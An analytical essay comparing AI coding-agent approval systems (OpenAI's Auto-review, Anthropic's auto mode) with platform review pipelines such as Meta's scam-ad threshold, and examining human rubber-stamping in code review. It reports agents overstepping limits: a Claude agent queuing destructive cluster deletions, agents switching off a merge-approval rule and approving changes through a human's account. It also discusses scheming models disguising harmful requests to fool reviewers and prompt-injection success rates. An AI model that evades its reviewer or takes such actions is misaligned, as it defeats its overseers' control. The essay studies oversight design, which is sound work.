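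According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer is separate from the main agent because training rewards the main agent for completing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. In April, the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended.

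OpenAI's illustrative snapshot covers 10,000 actions inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied | 7 |

Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. The snapshot shows that Auto-review rarely interrupts users, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions Auto-review catches.

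#### Test results

To measure false rejections, OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with users' own in a sample of sessions from March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false rejection rate was 0.9%. But users probably approved some requests they should have refused, so the true rate may be lower.

OpenAI tested Auto-review on existing and synthetic cases of harmful actions because internal use had produced too few dangerous ones. It reported catch rates of 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injections that tried to run code from elsewhere, expose secrets or upload data. The second rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that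 researchers often agreed. If so, some of the drop reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful.

OpenAI also reported that Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench. It counted a run as a success if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it. This measure is generous because a run would count even if Auto-review rejected a different action and let the harmful one through.

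In the overeager tests, Auto-review missed 10% of cases and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates can't be compared directly. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions, and the results don't show that the tests were equally difficult.

#### What Auto-review does not cover

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never examines its actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's testers also found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, even without a scheming model.

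In discussing auto mode, Anthropic says a classifier that judges actions can catch a model that conceals its reasoning if the resulting action breaks a rule. If the action looks harmless and only the reasoning reveals the problem, a different monitor has to read the reasoning.

### How the two designs differ

According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool results and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, although it rarely does. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where a job name came from, which Anthropic's March classifier could not. However, a misleading explanation or a hostile web page can also influence the reviewer more directly. Anthropic's experiment supports leaving out the agent's messages and tool results, but it tested one model with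 one set of instructions, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's reviewer.

Another difference is the sandbox, which enforces its limits without having to detect whether an action is dangerous. In the snapshot, it left only 7.2% of actions for a model to judge. Auto mode can also run with a sandbox, but the March design did not depend on one.

OpenAI's Codex stops if Auto-review denies three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed, within a single turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can deny it again.

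Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to directly compare three Claude models in auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The evaluators ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

This gap is weak evidence that Anthropic has the better reviewer. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access was 19.03%, which suggests that the sandbox and Auto-review together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result. OpenAI's own figures describe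 the even older April version.

### Comparison with platform pipelines

Both systems sort submissions by risk, as Cloudflare does when it assigns more reviewers to sensitive code. They differ from most platforms in how they handle difficult cases. Google Play passes such a case to a trained analyst, whereas auto mode gives it to the same model with more time to reason and usually involves a person only after repeated refusals. In OpenAI's snapshot, three actions in 10,000 reached a person.

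Platforms have also learned not to rely on what submitters tell them. Amazon accepts safety test results directly from laboratories, and Claude Code now checks for unsaved work itself instead of depending on the agent to report it. A reviewer can learn more from this evidence without giving the submitter another chance to influence the verdict.

Auto mode is stricter about missing verdicts than ClawHub, where a new skill may be available before its scan finishes. In the current version of auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server is responsible for reviewing it but returns no verdict.

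AI approvals can also be checked afterwards. OpenAI (2026) describes an AI system that investigates security alerts about Codex by reading logs of the user's request, the agent's actions and the approval decisions. It passes its analysis to the company's security team. Like Google's scans of published apps, this can uncover a false approval and limit further damage. A scan can find a bad app before many people install it, but a deletion is complete as soon as the agent runs the command.

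The biggest difference between reviewing apps and reviewing a coding agent's actions is the role of consent. An app store applies the same rules to every developer, and a scam app breaks them whoever submits it. A coding agent's reviewer may have to approve a deletion for one user and block the identical deletion for another, depending on what each user said. Platforms' experience of recognising harmful content is little help in judging consent, and most of the auto mode mistakes that Anthropic examined were errors in that judgement.

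## Where the approval threshold is set, and by whom

No threshold prevents both kinds of mistake, because lowering it makes the pipeline block more harmless submissions and raising it lets more harmful ones through. The best choice depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does, and a company that does not bear all of that damage may choose a threshold that suits itself better than the people it exposes to harm.

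### The threshold rule

Suppose a submission has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *F* be the cost of a false rejection and *H* the cost of a false approval. Blocking is a mistake only if the submission is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Approving is a mistake only if the submission is harmful, so its expected cost is *pH*. The reviewer should block when approving has the higher expected cost:

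*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *H*) > *F*, so the reviewer should block when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if they are equal and falls to 25% if a false approval costs three times as much as a false rejection, as in an example in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023).

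A threshold of 95% requires *F* = 0.95(*F* + *H*), so *F* is 19 times *H*. A company that chooses between blocking and approving on this basis treats wrongly blocking one submitter as being as bad as letting 19 harmful ones through. If 100 advertisers each have a 94% chance of being fraudsters, a 95% threshold lets all 100 stay, although on average 94 of them are fraudsters.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 95 of every 100 submissions scored at 0.95 are harmful. Many models produce scores that only rank submissions from less to more suspicious, and *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that such scores are not enough. Suppose a detector is overconfident and only 70% of the submissions it scores at 0.95 are harmful. A threshold of 0.95 then blocks submissions that have a 70% chance of being harmful, which is less lenient than it looks and is right if *F* is a little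 over twice *H*.

The harm from a wrong decision also varies between submissions, so the threshold can too. An advert for a fake investment fund can do more damage than one that exaggerates what a shampoo does, so the pipeline should block it on weaker evidence.

Software can also escalate a case to a person. Suppose a human review costs *R* and always gives the right answer. Escalating is then cheapest when *R* is less than both *pH* and (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* lies between *R*/*H* and 1 − *R*/*F*. If both mistakes cost 100 and a review costs 5, software should approve everything below 5%, block everything above 95% and send the rest to a person. So a 95% threshold for automatic blocking can be sensible even if the two mistakes are equally bad, as long as somebody reviews the uncertain cases below it.

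### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal Meta documents written between 2021 and 2025. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta charged more to advertisers who fell below that threshold but whom it still considered likely scammers.

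Meta introduced these higher prices, which it called "penalty bids", in 2024. Advertisers on its platforms compete in an auction for each chance to show an advert. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, and suspected fraudsters have to pay more to win. Meta would sell fewer scam adverts but earn more from each, which would offset part of the lost revenue. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. Stone said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

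A penalty bid does less damage than a ban when the suspected advertiser is honest, because the advertiser loses some money instead of an account. But unlike escalation, charging more does not help establish whether the advertiser is a fraudster, and people still see the adverts that win. Meta also keeps the extra money instead of giving it to the victims. The scammers most able to pay are probably those who take the most from each victim.

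#### Volume and revenue

One document from December 2024 estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning adverts with clear signs of fraud. (This counts every appearance, so there were far fewer different adverts.) Another document put the revenue from them at about $7 billion a year. Meta also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from a broader category that included scams, illegal gambling and banned goods.

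Meta gave larger advertisers more leeway. A small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Losing a large advertiser costs Meta more, so *F* is higher from its point of view. But a large advertiser's scams also reach more people, which raises *H*. The threshold rule justifies favouring large advertisers only if *F* grows faster than *H* as advertisers get larger.

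According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. This limit covered honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as scams. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk. If Meta applied the limit strictly, the team could not have blocked the adverts behind even 4% of that revenue, however certain it was that they were fraudulent.

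#### Meta's reply

Stone said the documents gave a selective view of Meta's approach. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it included many legitimate adverts and that Meta had later found the true figure was lower, but would not disclose that figure. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Stone also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

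The fall in reports is evidence of progress, but it is hard to know how much, because reports would also fall if people concluded that reporting was pointless. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much to celebrate the fall when Meta had been failing to act on valid reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these.

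In the replies that Reuters printed, Stone did not dispute the 95% threshold. A high bar for bans is reasonable, because a mistaken ban harms an honest business. It is also unclear whether Meta's scores were calibrated. The threshold alone therefore does not prove that Meta considered a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as a fraudster who stayed. Meta's treatment of suspects below the threshold is more damaging, because the company charged them more for advertising when it could have investigated them.

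### Who pays for false approvals

A platform's operator sets the threshold and earns money from what it approves, while much of the harm from false approvals falls on other people. If the operator bears the full cost *F* of a false rejection but only a share *s* of the cost *H* of a false approval, the best threshold for the operator is *F* / (*F* + *sH*). When the two mistakes are equally costly overall, the right threshold is 50%, but an operator that bears only a nineteenth of the harm would do best for itself at 95%.

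Even this leaves out the money the fraudster pays the operator. If that payment exceeds the operator's share of the harm, the operator loses by blocking the fraudster even when it is certain of fraud. Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, according to one of its documents, and according to another, revenue from the legally riskier scam adverts would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Meta, argued in Lazarus's *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (2025) that advertising works less well for every advertiser once people stop trusting it. That loss of trust also harms the operator, but the harm arrives slowly and is hard to attribute to any one decision.

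The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces two later Reuters findings that help to separate incentives from technical limits. In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud by advertisers in China. The share of Meta's Chinese revenue from scams and other banned adverts fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Whatever the reason for the change, Meta had shown that it could remove much more fraud than it usually did. When an employee later asked whether Meta would punish partners whose accounts carried many banned adverts, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high".

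Taiwan's government changed the incentive by requiring platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and telling Meta that it would pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advert it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam adverts fell by 96% and adverts impersonating people by 94%. The drop cannot be attributed to verification alone, since Taiwan also scans adverts with its own AI system and runs a portal for reports. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29% in the places that required it. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta showed the blocked adverts more often.

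Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by turning some advertisers away. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Google also earns money from adverts, but it began introducing universal verification in 2020 and says it has now verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to approve advertisers, but they don't always follow it.

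### Lawsuits and regulation since the Reuters reports

Courts and regulators can make the operator bear more of the harm, but results in the United States have so far been mixed. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore dismissed a case over fraudulent property adverts because of Section 230, a law that shields online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over share scams that had cost investors nearly $30 million, ruling that federal securities law barred the claims. Where such rulings stand, victims bear the loss unless they can recover it from the scammers.

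Other plaintiffs have built their cases on the internal documents. In May 2026 Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) argued that Meta had already identified the advertisers paying penalty bids as likely scammers and needed only to reject their adverts. The county also argued that scammers push up auction prices for honest businesses. It alleged "on information and belief" that Meta can raise the 95% threshold to meet revenue targets, meaning that its lawyers believe this but don't claim direct knowledge. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam adverts, as Stanciuc reported in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026). The state wants the court to make Meta give up its profits from the adverts and to appoint a monitor.

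In September 2026 a German court held that Meta can be liable for fake adverts placed by others and ordered it to remove them and pay damages. The operator of a financial website sued after fraudsters used its brand and its founder's image, and it had reported nearly 260 violations, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026).

On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the Commission found millions of deceptive adverts and said Meta had not properly assessed how serious the problem was. Meta rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam adverts in the past year.

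If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's annual worldwide revenue, or over $12 billion on 2025 figures. A fine of that size would invalidate the calculation in Meta's documents. But the Commission's fines under the law have been far below the maximum. PPC Land cites €120 million for the social network X and €200 million for the online marketplace Temu. The expected penalty also depends on whether regulators can detect the problem, and Meta took steps to clean up the results of searches it thought regulators were running.

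### Thresholds for AI agents

Anthropic's auto mode also has a threshold, which Anthropic sets through its instructions to the fast filter and the second look rather than as a number. Changing those instructions changes how suspicious an action must look to be stopped.

Suppose the classifier reviews 100,000 actions and 100 of them are dangerous. That base rate is invented, but Anthropic measured the following error rates for the March version of auto mode. Both stages together had a false rejection rate of 0.4% and a false approval rate of 17%. The fast filter alone had a false rejection rate of 8.5% and a false approval rate of 6.6%.

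| | Fast filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | About 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions approved | About 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.1% | 17% |

Even after the second look, about five in six of auto mode's blocks are mistakes. Meta, by contrast, would not ban an advertiser unless it was 95% certain. Auto mode can act on much weaker evidence because, as Anthropic explains, a false rejection usually means only a single retry for the agent, while a wrongful ban can cut off an honest firm's advertising.

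The second look prevents about 8,100 false rejections and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, or roughly 780 fewer false rejections for each additional false approval. It is worth having if a dangerous action does less harm, on average, than 780 false rejections. If each false rejection wastes 30 seconds, that is six and a half hours of lost time. Many unwanted actions take less time than that to fix, but losing a production database could do far more damage. The answer also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, the second look would prevent about 7,800 false rejections for each additional false approval, which would make it much easier to justify.

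#### The cost of blocking too much

False rejections do more harm as they accumulate. With the fast filter alone, a long session would reach the March limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, on average. Users who tire of interruptions may turn the checks off, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions already start with permission checks bypassed. A stricter threshold could therefore let more dangerous actions through overall if it led enough users to turn the checks off. OpenAI likewise chose to keep false alarms low in its code reviewer.

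This argument is sound, but a company that wants fewer interruptions for commercial reasons can use it too. Testing it would require data on how many users turn the checks off at different thresholds, not just counts of refusals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions a customer where about 10% of sessions included a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful without getting in the way. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would include a refusal even if every action were harmless.

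#### How AI developers' incentives compare

AI developers, like platforms, gain from approvals. An agent that works for hours without stopping is more useful, and Anthropic reports that among its business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests, though some of the difference may reflect who chooses auto mode. If the agent deletes something it shouldn't, the customer usually bears the immediate loss.

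However, the customer also benefits from the speed. People who see a scam advert on Facebook have no say over Meta's threshold and gain nothing from the sale of the advert. A company that uses Claude Code can go back to manual approval, add rules that no employee can override or switch to another product. Anthropic also uses auto mode by default for its own work in Claude Code, so some of the false approvals damage its own systems. Anthropic published its 17% miss rate, whereas Meta's threshold became public through leaked documents.

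These differences reduce the incentive problem for agents but don't remove it. Many customers will keep whatever threshold the developer chose, particularly now that auto mode is the default. In August 2026 Anthropic also stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's work. This gives customers one less reason to switch the classifier off, but it gives Anthropic a reason to keep each review cheap.

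The case for letting customers set the threshold is weakest when an agent can harm other people. In one incident that auto mode prevented at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs in progress. People whose work depends on such a system may have had no part in deciding how closely to supervise the agent. An agent that sends out personal data can harm people who don't know the agent exists.

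Competition may make this worse. A customer who tries two coding agents will notice every false rejection, but may not discover a false approval for months, if at all. A developer can therefore win customers more easily by reducing false rejections than by reducing false approvals, even when the false approvals do those customers more harm.

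## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

A threshold protects people only if the reviewer is more suspicious of harmful submissions than of harmless ones. Rubber-stamping means giving approval that depends little on what a submission contains. It can be measured by dividing the share of harmful submissions that a reviewer blocks by the share of harmless ones it blocks. A reviewer with a ratio of 50 is 50 times as likely to block a harmful submission as a harmless one, while a reviewer with a ratio of 1 blocks both equally often, so its decisions give no information about which submissions are harmful.

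The approval rate can't show which kind of reviewer a pipeline has. Suppose three reviewers see the same 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are harmful, and each approves 99% of them:

| Reviewer | Harmful submissions blocked | Harmless submissions blocked | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 95 of 100 | 5 of 9,900 | About 1,900 |
| Inattentive | 20 of 100 | 80 of 9,900 | About 25 |
| Random | 1 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 1 |

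Only the random reviewer is strictly a rubber stamp. The inattentive reviewer still bases its blocks on what it sees, but it lets 80 harmful submissions through, so a useful test must also report the share of harmful submissions that the reviewer blocks.

Discrimination can improve even as the approval rate rises. In Anthropic's March tests of auto mode, adding the second look raised the share of harmless actions approved from 91.5% to 99.6% and increased discrimination from about 11 to about 200.

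### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

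People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

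The published results also leave out how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so the testers' discrimination can only be estimated roughly. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their discrimination was about 4.5 overall, and it fell from nearly 6 early in a session to under 2 after 50 prompts, which is close to rubber-stamping.

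#### What users approve in practice

Users approve the other 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate would therefore be high even if users reviewed every prompt carefully.

When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may simply dislike the design. The rate therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the one for permission prompts, but the rejections do suggest that people read plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and determines what the agent will do next, whereas a permission prompt may show one technical command among dozens.

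Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Among the flagged real sessions that Anthropic compared, 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions involved serious unrequested harm, a difference in the same direction as in the experiment. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is roughly as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

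But the percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, so they are not rates of harm across all sessions. If the systems flag manual and auto mode sessions for different reasons, the two groups differed from the start. And if the model that graded the actions tends to miss the same harmful ones as the auto mode classifier, it will undercount the harm that auto mode let through.

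#### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so the task should have been easier than normal. The direction of the overall bias is unclear.

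An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found much better human judgement under different conditions. It had 113 people with no software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day, and took about 11 minutes on average. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, which gives a discrimination of about 10.

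Some of the actions they approved were hardly harmful. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

Yan made the task easier in several ways. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Participants had just considered examples of similar actions, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. There were only eighteen prompts, too few to tire most people. The two studies differ too much to show which of these factors mattered most, but together they suggest that people distinguish good requests from bad ones reasonably well when prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing. Coding agents' permission prompts usually have none of these properties.

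### What merge rates show about code review

Researchers who study code review rarely know which changes were harmful, so they count merges, approvals and comments instead. Many use the same dataset, AIDev, which records pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review shared code. Its records of agents' work date from 2025, when agents were much weaker. Any peculiarities in the dataset can also affect all the studies that use it.

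Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 of these pull requests. Their main comparison covers those that reviewers had commented on but not formally approved or rejected. Projects merged 804 of the 1,176 (68.4%) that only people had commented on, and 127 of the 281 (45.2%) that only automated reviewers had commented on. No pull request with AI-only review had a formal approval, so someone or something else must have made each decision to merge.

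Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that AI should assist human reviewers and not replace them. That may be good advice, but merge rates are weak evidence for it. A reviewer who approved everything would tend to raise the merge rate, and one who found serious faults would lower it. Some of the "AI" reviewers were conventional scanners. GitHub's security scanner, for instance, had reviewed 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that closed without merging. If it had found real vulnerabilities, closing those pull requests was the right outcome.

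A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone judged the code. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests from agents in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* In 228 cases no person had meaningfully engaged with the change, and another 142 duplicated other work. Human attention may therefore be a sign that a project already wants a change, which would raise the merge rate after human review regardless of the quality of the review.

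The merge rate also depends on who has permission to merge. In the five repositories studied in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. When someone other than the author had approved the change, the rates were almost the same, at 95% and 96%. Without that approval, 12% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of people's, which their authors usually merged themselves. In one project, a deletion that stalled under a bot's account was merged when a person submitted it.

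#### Whether reviewers are too comfortable with agents' code

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that agents' code contains more redundancy and that reviewers "actually feel better about approving it". It attributes both claims to *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which supports the first within limits but does not establish the second.

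To measure redundancy, Huang and colleagues scored how similar in meaning each new function was to the functions already in the project, then took the highest score in each pull request. These scores averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. This suggests that agents more often rewrite something that already exists, so someone who later fixes one copy may miss the other. But the measurement covers only 617 pull requests in a single project, crewAI, and a score of 0.287 does not mean that 28.7% of the code was duplicated.

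To study reviewers' reactions, the researchers ran an emotion classifier on pull request comments from a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' work scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers infer that plausible code may lead reviewers to relax, which is possible, but people may also be less inclined to get angry at a machine. The classifier was trained on general English, and the researchers did not test whether reviewers missed the redundancy or approved the code more readily because of how they felt.

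#### Merges without a human reviewer

Estimates of how often agents' code is merged without human review vary widely, mostly because researchers define review differently. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced 2,860 public projects, where the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the steady 14% for people's pull requests.

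That is encouraging, but the definition counts the developer who set the agent to work as a reviewer. On average across projects, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' merged pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether the agent is regarded as the author, in which case the developer is checking another's work, or as a tool, in which case the developer is reviewing their own.

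Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts only people other than the author as reviewers. In a sample of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, 44.3% had no such reviewer. The share ranged by agent from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, though the sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about individual agents.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review of any kind on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Much of this reflects which projects the agents were working in. In projects where the dataset also had human-written changes, 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's had no review. When people commented on agents' work, 28% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check.

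The official record can also show a human approval that no person gave. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a financial software start-up where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, each change to the main code needed approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by bots, all 263 merges in the next two weeks met this rule. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on Manji's own decisions, while others left the judgement to the agent, and nobody recorded which were which. The 71 approvals therefore can't all be counted as rubber stamps, and an auditor reading GitHub's records could not tell whether any given one was.

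### Why approval loses its meaning

A high approval rate can have several causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing about another.

#### Fatigue

Fatigue, or habituation, means a reviewer examines later cases less carefully because of the earlier ones. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both called this fatigue a core weakness of confirmation prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

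The most detailed evidence from code review is in Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), *Habituation at the Gate*. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that the effect of experience remained after controlling for the date and the size of the change.

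Neither result shows that reviewers got worse at telling good code from bad. If the agents' code improved over those seven months, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits better, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code could produce that pattern too, and they had no measure of the code's quality.

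Pipelines can tire reviewers by requiring approvals that need no thought. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed since the reviewer saw it. The rule is sensible, but 29 of those changes only brought the submission up to date with the main code. One engineer told Manji that re-approving an unchanged proposal after such an update took "close to zero effort".

#### Volume

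Even a fresh reviewer can't examine everything if submissions arrive faster than anyone can read them. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this problem at Apache DataFusion, an open-source project for querying data. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. Writing a pull request used to take enough work to show that the author cared about the project, but an agent can now produce one from a short prompt.

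The immediate result at DataFusion was a backlog. Volunteers can let a submission wait, and Lamb now tries to put as much effort into a review as the author seems to have put into the submission. High volume is more likely to lead reviewers to rubber-stamp when somebody is waiting for an answer, as a developer is when an agent stops mid-task to ask for permission.

#### Deference to an earlier green light

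A reviewer may also approve because an earlier check has passed. Spinellis's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that writing code by hand forces programmers to understand the system, because otherwise they fail. Nothing forces someone reviewing an AI's change that has already passed its tests to understand it, so they can approve it while mistakenly believing that they do. People also tend to trust automated recommendations too much, and AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

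Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they demanded more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The share who said they would withhold approval while still uncertain was 19.4% for human-written changes and 43.9% for AI-written ones. Their actual behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

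A second approval given out of deference is worth less than it appears, because it repeats the first. One Bashi AI engineer told Manji that the least useful reviews "only re-confirmed what CI [the automated tests] already showed". Both engineers found review worthwhile when they checked a change against something outside it, such as real data. In one case, a test had passed in the automated system, but an engineer ran it five times and it failed three times.

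#### No power to refuse

Some reviewers can tell good work from bad, but their verdict has no effect. The clearest case is an approval given after the action has been taken. During a security repair at Bashi AI, agents switched off the approval rule for individual merges, and reviewers approved many of the changes only after they were merged. By then, a refusal could have led to a reversal, but it was too late to stop the merge.

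In a milder version, an author can merge code without approval, as in the repositories in *Merged, Not Measured*. Meta's fraud team may have been in a similar position if the limit on how much revenue it could cost the company was as firm as the leaked documents suggest. Training such reviewers to be more vigilant would change little, so the company has to give their refusals some effect.

### What a machine reviewer escapes

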